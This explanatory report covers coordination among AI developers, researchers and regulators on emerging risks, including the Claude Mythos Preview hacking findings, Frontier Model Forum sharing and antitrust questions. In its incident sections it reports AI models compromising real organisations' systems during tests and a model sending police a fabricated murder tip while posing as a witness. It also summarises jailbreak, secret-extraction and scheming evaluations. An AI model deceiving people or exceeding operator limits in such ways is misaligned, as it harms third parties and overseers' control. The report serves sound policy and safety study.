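# Coordination between AI developers, researchers and regulators on emerging risks

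## What has to be coordinated, and why can no one party do it alone?

Coordination on emerging AI risks is the exchange of warnings, test results and incident reports among the companies that build the most capable AI systems (frontier developers), the outside researchers who study those systems, and the governments that oversee them. An emerging risk is one that is new or has only recently become plausible, so there is little or no record of harm to learn from. Much of the exchange is voluntary, but the law now requires parts of it.

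### A finding in April 2026

On 7 April 2026 the American developer Anthropic announced that its unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic had not trained the model for this. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) attributes the ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. In a test on the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview produced a working attack 181 times, whereas the company's previous model had done so twice in several hundred attempts.

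Anthropic's own staff knew first, followed by organisations that Anthropic picked. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of the scheme, names eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and mentions more than 40 other organisations with access. These organisations were meant to find and fix vulnerabilities in their own systems before models like this became common.

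Access within the US government was uneven. Anthropic briefed the Commerce Department and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect infrastructure such as banks and power plants. Two weeks after the announcement, CISA still could not use the model, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), although the National Security Agency (NSA) was using it and a Commerce Department testing centre was reportedly trying it out. Britain did better, with its AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, running its own trials and publishing the results within a week.

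Most other European governments had seen almost nothing of Claude Mythos. Politico asked officials at eight national cyber agencies, and only Germany's confirmed that it was in talks with Anthropic. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* adds that those talks had not led to a test. The EU AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models for the European Commission, also talked to Anthropic but did not get access. One of its officials confirmed this to an audience that included IAPP, the privacy professionals' association. The EU's cybersecurity agency eventually got access to a successor, Mythos 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*.

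The people running the flawed software were exposed, because more than 99% of the flaws had no patch on the day of the announcement. Anthropic withheld the details, since publishing them would have given attackers a list of targets. Such details are an information hazard, meaning true information that could help someone cause harm if it spread. But secrecy also hindered defenders. According to Tech Brew's *Mythos was built behind closed doors. Now everyone's on notice*, confidentiality terms at first kept Anthropic's partners from sharing what they learned, and the company loosened them only later. Meanwhile, a few unauthorised people in a private online forum got into the model on the day Anthropic announced its plan. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported this on 21 April, the same day as the news that CISA had no access.

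### What each party sees and lacks

Developers have the models, the logs and the results of internal tests. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had accessed the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own cybersecurity test runs and found that three of its models had compromised real systems belonging to three organisations. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) gives the company's explanation that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. An academic or a regulator could not have done this review without the logs. But Anthropic did it only after a rival's disclosure, so having the logs was not enough for the incidents to be found.

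Outside researchers are independent and often have skills that a developer lacks. Describing its work with American and British government testers, Anthropic said that public bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws) produce many varied reports, while specialist teams find subtler flaws. After the July incidents, Anthropic also planned an independent review with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. But outsiders lack access, which usually depends on the developer's consent, and the context to explain what they see. When one institute reported that Anthropic and OpenAI models had acted out of bounds in its tests, Anthropic replied that the testers had removed safeguards and worked under "deliberately permissive conditions", according to KRDO, a Colorado broadcaster. Anthropic still had to open its own investigation to establish what had happened.

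Governments hold classified intelligence and legal power. Senator Mark Warner, citing the head of the NSA, said the Anthropic model had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. His remark is second-hand, and both the NSA and Anthropic declined to comment when KIRO 7, a Seattle station, covered it. But no company could lawfully have run such a test alone. The Trump administration used its legal power in June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its latest models. OpenAI then held back a new model at the administration's request and offered it first to government-approved partners (Fortune, 2026).

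Governments are short of the skilled staff and information they need to assess the technology. CISA had lost more than a third of its workforce by April 2026. The EU AI Office had over 125 staff but had struggled to hire, in part because of rigid pay scales. The UK government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023) described a "large information asymmetry" between those who develop frontier AI and those who oversee or use it.

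UK AISI comes closest to combining the parties' strengths in one body, and its Mythos tests show both the value and the limits of that. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a 73% success rate on expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also built a simulated corporate network with a 32-step attack that it estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. But the network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not tell whether it would succeed against a well-defended target. To find out, the institute would need help from companies that run such defences.

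### Why emerging risks are hard to regulate

David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, described the underlying difficulty in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Society can still steer a technology while it is young, but doesn't yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). The UCLA Law Review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds that control is slow partly because people and institutions have by then adjusted to the technology, and some have an interest in keeping it as it is.

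With frontier AI, the early stage can be very short. In November 2025, UK AISI estimated that models' cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had lowered that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded that pace by a wide margin, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. A rule that takes two years to draft would be based on badly outdated information.

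Legal powers can also be triggered late. Laura Caroli, a researcher who helped to draft the EU AI Act, told Politico that the law had sidelined the EU because Anthropic had not put Mythos on the market. The law may still have applied, since EU guidelines count some internal uses as placing a model on the market, and the Commission was still examining the question. In April 2026, restrictions would still have caused little disruption because hardly anybody had the model, but the authorities with the power to impose them were unsure whether their powers applied.

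In the Mythos case, one company had the early knowledge of harm that Collingridge's dilemma supposes does not exist. Coordination can help in such cases by passing what one party knows to another that can act while acting is still easy. It does not help with dangers that nobody has noticed. For those, Collingridge advised staying flexible. Genus and Stirling list among his remedies keeping several technical options open, choosing technologies that tolerate error, and curbing the dogmatism of experts. They also point out that knowledge about a class of similar decisions can help avoid big mistakes before anyone understands the particular technology. This is one reason designers of AI reporting systems keep returning to the examples of aviation and nuclear power.

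### Sharing, reporting and responding

People often use "information sharing", "incident reporting" and "incident response" interchangeably. In May 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit through which leading developers exchange safety information, tried to separate them in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*. The distinctions below are the Forum's.

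| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Learning together and preventing harm | Giving authorities a view of safety and security | Containing the damage and repairing it |
| Timing | Continuous, with or without an incident | After an incident, within a set window | In real time, once someone has identified the incident |
| Direction | Among all parties | One way, usually from company to authority | Depends on the case |
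| Actors | Companies, researchers, governments | Regulators and oversight bodies, which receive the company's notice | The developer's internal teams and the affected parties |

Sharing information depends on trust. A company that expects candid remarks to lead to a fine or a lawsuit will stop making them, so the Forum wants sharing channels that do not accidentally trigger reporting duties. Reporting requires somebody to define which events count. Response requires people who are ready to act, and a reporting law does not create them, so an agency can receive a good notice and have nobody free to deal with it.

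The scheme becomes contentious over near-misses. The Frontier Model Forum would leave most of them to voluntary sharing because it thinks a broad duty to report would bury the serious cases and discourage early warnings. The UK government's 2023 document had suggested that companies report near-misses to the authorities as well, so that officials could anticipate later incidents. The Forum's worry about too many reports is reasonable, but its members would have to file them, so narrow definitions suit them. A voluntary channel among companies also leaves regulators dependent on what those companies choose to pass on. In slides for a government workshop two days later, the Forum stated that it has no part in mandatory reporting.

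The July search of Anthropic's logs spans the three columns. OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own. The disclosure served as shared information for Anthropic and led to the discovery of three more incidents that needed a response.

### Control incidents and near-misses

In October 2026 three US agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, published definitions of events caused by AI agents. An agent is an AI system that can take actions by itself in pursuit of a goal, for example by running programs or using websites. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* defines a control incident as one or more agents taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise the explicit or implicit limits their operator set, whether those limits define the task or protect human oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it, so harm done by an agent that a hacker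 has hijacked does not count. A control incident can occur even if nobody outside the company is affected.

The American definition of a near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The British document of 2023 defined it as an AI system coming close to causing substantial harm. The American definition therefore applies earlier, even when the failure of control might have been harmless.

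In a cybersecurity incident, a computer system or its information is the target, while in a control incident, the AI system is the source. The forum users who got into Mythos without permission caused a cybersecurity incident, because their target was Anthropic's model.

In July 2026, in a control incident that involved no hacking, an Anthropic model submitted a fabricated tip about an unsolved homicide to the Philadelphia police through a public website, posing as someone who might know about the case. According to the police, Anthropic said the model was running a test that had it interact with randomly selected websites. The ban on lying to detectives was implicit, since hardly any operator would think to write it down. US authorities criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report the event, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia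 police* (2026).

One event can also be both, as seems true of the test runs that compromised three organisations' systems, with Anthropic's models as the source and other people's computers as the target. A company that treats every incident as a cybersecurity matter would catch that case but could easily miss the police tip.

### From promises to duties

The first arrangements were promises by companies. In July 2023, seven American companies made voluntary commitments at the White House, including to share information about AI risks with one another and with governments. That October, Britain based its list of safety practices on these commitments, before hosting the first AI Safety Summit. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies from several countries promised to publish safety frameworks and set thresholds beyond which they would consider a model's risks intolerable. In March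 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's member firms created a standing channel between rivals by signing an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities.

Formal reporting expanded in 2026. California's SB 53, in force since January, requires frontier developers to report what it calls critical safety incidents, and the EU AI Act similarly requires reports of "serious incidents" involving the most powerful general-purpose models. Federal policy changed after the summer's agent incidents. The October definitions came with ten voluntary practices, including notifying the government. That same month, Anthropic reported the false police tip, along with visa forms that its models had filed during tests, and the White House made disclosure compulsory (Stan, *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police*, 2026). The administration called the new duty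 "a critical national security obligation" (NPR, *Why did an Anthropic AI model file a fake homicide report?*, 2026).

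## How do rival developers share safety information?

The disclosure duties of 2026 require companies to report to governments. Information sharing between companies is still mostly voluntary, and the standing channel for it is the agreement that members of the Frontier Model Forum signed in March 2025.

### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

The Frontier Model Forum started on a small scale, helping to notify researchers at the other member firms after Anthropic published several jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and OpenAI published reports on people who misused its models. Meanwhile, it spent about a year working out with the members' experts and lawyers what the firms could share and what legal protection they needed. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, published on 28 March 2025, reports that every member signed the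 agreement. The members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

Anything a firm shares has to fit one of these categories:

- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws that could compromise a model's safety or security. A jailbreak is one example. Another is data poisoning, where somebody plants harmful material in the data that a model learns from.
- **Threats** are attempts to get into a frontier model or manipulate it without permission. A firm might share an attacker's methods, or technical traces that would help others recognise the same attacker.
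- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could contribute to large-scale harm. The Forum's examples include help with biological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and a model's capacity to act autonomously.

The Forum deliberately kept the list short, to bring together the teams that fix these particular problems and spare them loosely relevant material. The list has no category for incidents or near-misses, even though the Forum argues that voluntary channels suit most near-misses better than mandatory reports do. A firm could still share a near-miss that exposed a flaw in a safeguard. The fake murder tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police would fit less well, since nobody attacked the model and writing a plausible message hardly counts as a dangerous capability.

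Under the 2025 terms, only member firms may see what the others share. They may use it for nine listed purposes, all of which the Frontier Model Forum ties to safety and security. These include improving threat detection, designing tests, and generating training data to close a known safety gap. A company that hears of a rival's alarming result can therefore check its own models for the same ability, but it may not use the information to build a stronger product. The list does not include passing a rival's warning on to a government or to the owner of an affected computer system. The Forum also built legal and technical systems to keep the exchange confidential, protect intellectual property, and comply with antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors.

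Much less is public about the procedure. The Forum's announcement and its two accounts of the agreement in 2026 do not explain how a firm submits an item, whether every member receives it, or whether the sender can stay anonymous, and they give no deadlines. Since the agreement is voluntary, a firm can presumably keep a finding to itself.

### What the members have shared

The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reports that members had shared information covered by the agreement, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum also used the agreement to develop guidance on "dual-use" prompts, which could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. For example, a medical student or somebody planning an attack might ask how a virus spreads. The guidance covers how models should respond to such prompts in biology and cybersecurity,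 and it comes with datasets for testing their answers.

It is hard to tell how much this sharing has achieved, because the update gives no count of shared items, no indication of how long a warning took to reach the other firms, and no example of a company that delayed a release or changed a safeguard because of a warning. In May 2026 the Forum wrote that sharing had "led to concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", again without naming any. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, had already found the details of the agreement's use "unclear" in *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

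Some of this secrecy is justified, because attackers could use a public collection of working jailbreaks. But the number of warnings and the average delay would be of little use to them, so this reason doesn't justify keeping those figures secret.

Claude Mythos Preview was an obvious case for the channel because its hacking skills are clearly a capability of concern. The Forum's May brief, published five weeks after Anthropic announced the model, doesn't mention it, so the brief doesn't show whether the other members received a warning through the Forum. Google and Microsoft got access through Project Glasswing, but that was Anthropic's own scheme.

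One reported use of the Forum concerns business as much as safety. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported that the three firms were using the Forum to detect "adversarial distillation". In distillation, a developer trains its own model on another model's answers, and the firms were worried about Chinese competitors doing this in breach of their terms of service. There is a safety argument for stopping it, because a copy could acquire a model's abilities without its safeguards. But copying also costs the original developer money, so companies have a commercial reason to share evidence of it that they don't have for sharing embarrassing test results.

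Developers can also warn rivals publicly. For example, OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face incident prompted Anthropic to search its own logs. This is better evidence that one developer's warning helped another than anything the Forum has published about its confidential channel.

### Testing each other's models

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's models, and both published their findings in August. They relaxed some safeguards outside the models that would have interfered with the tests. OpenAI (2025) compared Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with four of its own models, including o3 and o4-mini. It used the Claude models through a public API, so it had no special access to their inner workings.

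In some tests, OpenAI planted a secret in a model's instructions and tried to trick the model into revealing it. Both Claude models and o3 got perfect scores on the easier version, and the Claude models did at least as well as o3 on the harder one. The Claude models were weaker than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks. In tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often but also made more things up. OpenAI also tested for scheming, which broadly means deceiving people or covertly pursuing some other aim, and o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates overall. Reasoning before answering did not always help, and Opus 4 did worse on the scheming tests with reasoning switched on.

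Some of Anthropic's test results were unflattering to Anthropic. According to an unofficial summary, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, OpenAI's o3 behaved better than Claude Opus 4 on most measures. But GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing than comparable Claude models to cooperate with harmful requests. No model showed egregious misalignment, meaning behaviour badly at odds with what its developers intended. OpenAI replied that the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched OpenAI's existing research priorities. It also valued the tests in areas it had not focused on, such as whistleblowing and bizarre behaviour.

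These results do not amount to a ranking of the two companies. People working for OpenAI had developed some of the attacks by probing particular models, and OpenAI then reused the same prompts on the others. This may have favored Claude, whose weak points could be different. The automatic grader also made mistakes, and after OpenAI accounted for them, Claude and o3 performed equally well in one jailbreak scenario. heise online's *Jailbreak or drug lab?* adds that the two reports are not directly comparable because each company used its own procedures. The tests were also deliberately hard, so their failure rates are a poor guide to how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use.

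Timing is a bigger problem for anyone who wants early warnings. Both companies tested models that were already public, and OpenAI had released GPT-5 by the time the results came out. Testing by a rival would be more useful before a release, when the developer could still fix flaws before they reached customers. But the developer would then have to show a competitor an unfinished product.

The companies called the exercise a pilot and do not appear to have published a second round. OpenAI found the tests fairly straightforward to run and thought that standard testing software would make later rounds easier. Anthropic has since released a tool of roughly this kind, Petri, which its *Alignment Science Blog* describes as an open-source framework that uses AI agents to create test environments for other models. Such tools let a company test a rival's public models without the rival's help, but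 it would still need the rival's consent to relax safeguards or see anything unreleased.

### The talks of September 2026

A year after the pilot, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were discussing a permanent body. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who in July 2026 called for an American organisation to test the most powerful models before release. He expected industry to provide most of the money, because the body would need expensive computing power and very good staff. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that he modelled his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American brokerage firms.

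Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were already talking when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called on 12 September for AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. Three days later, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the three companies had been working together on safety for several weeks. He cited the airline industry as a precedent. He also said the companies needed no antitrust waiver, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

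As of 24 September, the companies hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the body, provisionally called the Standards Authority, would write common rules for pre-release tests, incident reports and the certification of outside auditors. The companies had not set out how it would enforce these rules. The plan differs from its model, FINRA, which can fine or expel its members and answers to a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission.

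Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had at first wanted federal oversight, according to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李's Chinese-language account of The Information's reporting. The White House had drafted an executive order for a regulator run jointly with industry, but the effort stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it. Officials then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved. The working group had still not decided whether the Standards Authority should test models itself. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre already does some of this work, though some members of the group doubted it had the resources to keep up.

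If the plan goes ahead, it could change what rivals learn about each other. Members of the Frontier Model Forum choose what to share, whereas a common reporting standard would specify which incidents a company must disclose. This change would depend on companies agreeing to be bound by the standard, and on the reports reaching other developers as well as the new body. A sceptic who had worked with the Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by founding another organisation.

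### Scoring the promises

The companies had promised to share information long before these talks, in the voluntary commitments they made to the White House from July 2023. In August 2025, Wang, Huang and colleagues published *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, which scored 16 signatories on the eight commitments using 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company got a point only if its own public documents up to the end of 2024 showed it had met the indicator. Two researchers separately scored every company and agreed on about 76% of the scores, and the full team settled the rest. The average company met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which had signed a year after the first group, scored lowest, at 13%.

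Four of the indicators dealt with information sharing:

| Indicator | Share of companies | Number out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Joined or set up a forum for sharing information | 100% | 16 |
| Shares information with other companies | 56.3% | 9 |
| Belongs to a forum that shares information on risks | 43.8% | 7 |
| Shares information with governments | 12.5% | 2 |

All 16 companies got a perfect score for joining a forum, but this is very weak evidence that they share safety information. They got the score because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, the earlier name of the Commerce Department's testing centre. Wang and colleagues could not establish that the consortium's members told one another about risks, so they gave no further credit for membership. Seven companies did get credit for sharing information on risks, most of them because they belonged to the Frontier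 Model Forum. That credit was also given for belonging to a suitable body, so a member could earn it without sharing much.

OpenAI and Anthropic were the only companies to score points for sharing information with governments, because they had signed agreements that let the US institute test their models directly. Wang and colleagues did not count testimony to Congress or the sale of AI systems to public agencies. This seems right, because neither has to involve a warning.

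A zero could mean that a company shared nothing or that it shared a lot privately. For most of the commitments, the companies had never promised to publish evidence, and some may not be free to disclose what they have told a government or another firm. The low figure for governments is therefore weak evidence that the other 14 companies shared nothing, though it is much better evidence that the public could not check. As a low-effort remedy, Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, listing what they have done about it.

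The Forum's six members had the six highest scores, averaging 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Perhaps membership helps firms keep their promises, but large AI developers also have more staff to write the documents on which the scores depend. The study can't show whether the Forum's agreement made a difference, because its evidence ends three months before the members signed.

More recent grades cover safety as a whole, so they are only indirect evidence about sharing. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranks OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because the company worked with a range of outside testers. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth. Three companies failed: xAI (US), DeepSeek (China) and Mistral (France), which came last.

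### Who is left out

None of those three companies, which did worst in the Future of Life Institute's grading, is among the six firms in the Forum's agreement, so they do not receive the warnings that the better-graded developers exchange. Keeping the group small has advantages, because every additional recipient of a jailbreak collection could leak it, and firms are more candid with people they trust. But a dangerous ability that appears first in a member's model will probably soon appear in other models too, given how fast UK AISI found cyber capabilities to be growing.

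In the distillation case, the Forum's members shared information about Chinese developers, so they seem unlikely to use the same channel to give DeepSeek a candid warning about, for example, a model's ability to help with biological weapons. Such a model would be equally dangerous wherever it was trained, but a private company can't easily solve this communication problem.

Developers of open-weight models, which anybody can download and run, especially need early warnings. Once people have copies, the developer can't recall the model or fix every copy, so a warning is most useful before release. Yet the planned Standards Authority did not expect to include Meta or many open-model developers in its first round of assessments. It might apply its standards to them later if their models reached a level of capability that the Authority would define.

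Aidan Gomez, chief executive of Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. In remarks quoted by The Straits Times, he accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to other developers being excluded from deciding who writes them. Cohere has a commercial interest in this objection, but excluding developers also matters for safety, because a developer that had no part in writing a reporting standard has less reason to follow it. Others then can't learn from the incidents it doesn't report.

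In February 2026 the Forum announced that it would try voluntary sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers. It also wants to distribute safety tools that are too sensitive to publish. Sharing these tools might be easier than sharing raw findings, because a developer could use a test for a dangerous ability without learning how a rival's model acquired it. By May the Forum was still working on the expansion and had not named any outside company that had joined.

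## Does competition law stop developers from coordinating on safety?

The Frontier Model Forum's agreement and the planned Standards Authority are both arrangements among competitors, so competition law (called antitrust law in the US) applies to them even if the companies want to make AI safer.

### What the law forbids

In the United States, the main rule is Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements almost automatically, such as those between rivals to fix prices, divide up customers or limit production. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which requires the plaintiff to show that the agreement harms competition. The defendants can then answer that it also benefits competition, for example by improving products, and the plaintiff can reply that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved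 the same benefits. Private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses.

A company acting alone doesn't break Section 1, so a developer can delay its own model for as long as it likes. Agreeing with a rival to delay can break it, even if the agreement isn't in writing.

Safety is not a general defence to a competition claim. In 1978, the US Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned its members from competing on price because it thought cheap engineering would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court held that defendants may argue that an agreement improves competition, but not that competition itself is harmful. This makes an agreement between AI developers to slow down harder to defend, because the usual argument for one is that competition makes each developer careless.

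The EU's equivalent is Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. It bans agreements and looser coordination ("concerted practices") that restrict competition, including by limiting technical development. An agreement can still be lawful if it promotes progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary, and leaves enough competition in the market. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. The agreement made their cars dirtier, which shows that agreements about technical standards can also make the public less safe.

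Rivals can break competition law just by exchanging information that helps them predict one another's behaviour. Courts and regulators consider how sensitive, recent and specific the information is, and how few companies dominate the market. The American Action Forum, a think tank, cites the US Justice Department's recent settlement with Agri Stats, which collects data from meat processors. The department had accused Agri Stats of spreading sensitive information that let the processors raise prices and cut output. Frontier AI also has few leading companies, but a warning about a dangerous ability is very different from data on prices.

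### From sharing a flaw to agreeing a pause

The legal risk depends mostly on how much of their freedom to compete the companies give up. The table roughly ranks four kinds of coordination by this risk.

| What rivals do | Main worry about competition | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Tell each other about a discovered flaw | Very little, unless they also agree how to treat a customer | Low |
| Share test results on unreleased models | Each learns what the other will soon sell | Low to moderate |
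| Agree on a common safety standard | The standard could shut out other firms or discourage better products | Moderate |
| Agree to slow or pause development | They directly limit output and innovation | High |

Telling a rival about a jailbreak reveals little about either company's prices or plans, and both companies' products improve if both fix the problem. The legal risk rises if the companies then act together. For example, the Forum's members have reportedly shared evidence that Chinese firms were copying their models. Sharing information about suspicious accounts is probably fine, but jointly deciding to refuse service to a particular firm could be an illegal boycott.

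Test results on an unreleased model are more sensitive because they can reveal what it does well and roughly when it will go on sale. A company that learns it is far ahead might also compete less hard. Developers can reduce this risk by having an independent tester hold the results and pass on only the warning, without release dates or details of how the model works. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly avoided this problem in their 2025 tests because they used models that were already public.

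Companies in many industries lawfully write standards together, but they sometimes use safety as a pretext for excluding competitors. In the 1980s, makers of steel conduit (the tubing that protects electrical wires) packed a meeting of the American association that writes the national electrical code to keep plastic conduit out of the code, arguing that plastic was a fire hazard. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against one of them in 1988. Under its 2023 guidelines, the European Commission is least likely to object to standards if any firm can help to write them, the process is transparent, compliance is voluntary, and everyone gets access on fair terms. The Standards Authority therefore faces a dilemma, because a voluntary safety standard would be legally safer but might achieve very little.

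In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett describe in detail the legally riskiest kind of coordination. Under their scheme, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain work and notifies the others, who pause related work. The developers then study the capability and add safeguards, and they resume only once they reach agreed safety thresholds.

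Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of coordinated pausing. In the mildest, pausing is voluntary and depends on public pressure. In the second, developers agree in advance to pause under certain conditions. In the third, a single auditor tests every developer's models, and all the developers agree to pause if one model fails. In the fourth, the law requires both the tests and the pause.

The two versions that rely on an agreement are the most exposed, because rivals promising to stop work looks a lot like rivals promising to limit output. Developers could reply that the pause is short and makes the product better, but a US court might not accept this, given the engineers' case. Even the voluntary version carries some risk in Europe, where telling a competitor about one's plans can be enough to establish a concerted practice. The legally required version mostly avoids the problem, since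 each company would stop because it had to. Alaga and Schuett think pausing is promising but single out antitrust law as an obstacle.

### The argument over a waiver

In April 2026, the Justice Department's acting antitrust chief, Omeed Assefi, said he wanted to be sure that AI companies "aren't running afoul of information-sharing and collaboration" (Semafor, *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*, 2026). The issue became much more prominent on 12 September, when Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down. He wanted the government to mediate between the companies or at least issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). Officials would not have to take part in the conversations.

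OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed the idea of consistent federal safety requirements but said that the companies didn't need to wait for an exemption. The two companies disagree less than they seem to, because they were partly talking about different things. Amodei wanted to discuss the pace of development, which is legally dangerous, whereas Altman wanted to give the public confidence in safety, which companies can largely do through testing and standards. Evan Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, leans towards OpenAI's view. He argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

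Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department. He said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time (Godoy, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, 2026). Regulations can keep new competitors out, and an exemption would then let the established firms stop competing with each other. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* attributes a similar view to the administration. Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic, but a company lawyer would be unlikely to ignore it.

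Zephyr Teachout, a law professor, opposed the request on different grounds in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026). She argues that companies can share safety information without colluding. In her view, the threat of lawsuits already deters dangerous products, just as it made cars safer, and a cartel would be powerful enough to escape that threat. She would rather strengthen private lawsuits, whistleblower laws and state enforcement.

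Teachout is probably right about most information sharing. I'm less convinced that liability could replace coordination on emerging risks. Early warnings are meant to prevent harm, whereas lawsuits usually follow it, and no company could pay for the damage from a true catastrophe. But developers could have an antitrust exemption and still be liable for harm.

 The exemption that two senators had proposed in July, for example, would leave product liability law as it is.

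### The Banks-Schiff exemption

Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, wrote that proposal, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). It would protect two kinds of conduct from antitrust law:

- **Sharing:** companies could exchange information or assistance, including staff and software, to deal with a listed security risk.
- **Delaying:** companies could agree to delay or limit the training, testing, release or use of AI to reduce such a risk. They would first have to send the Justice Department written notice of the risk and the scope of the restriction.

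The listed risks include theft or copying of models by countries such as China, help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, disruption of critical infrastructure, and AI that evades human oversight. The list also covers AI that improves itself in a way that could lead to one of these. It leaves out fraud and chatbots that encourage self-harm, so companies sharing information about those would get no new protection.

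A company that relied on the exemption would have to prove in court that it had acted in good faith and that no more than an "insubstantial" part of its conduct had another purpose. This could be hard for a company that also saved money by pausing. The bill's rules on sharing expressly deny protection to price-fixing, boycotts and the division of markets, but the bill has no matching clause for delays. Companies would only have to notify the Justice Department of a delay, without waiting for approval. The department would have to keep the notice from the public, so customers might never learn that rivals had agreed to hold back a product.

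Representative Bob Latta had offered a similar text in June, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (House Rules Committee, 2026). His version would also require companies to notify the FTC, and they would lose the exemption if either agency determined that they were acting in bad faith or unreasonably harming competition. Under the Senate bill, the Attorney General would have to argue this before a judge. Latta's version gives officials more control, but companies would be less certain of keeping the exemption.

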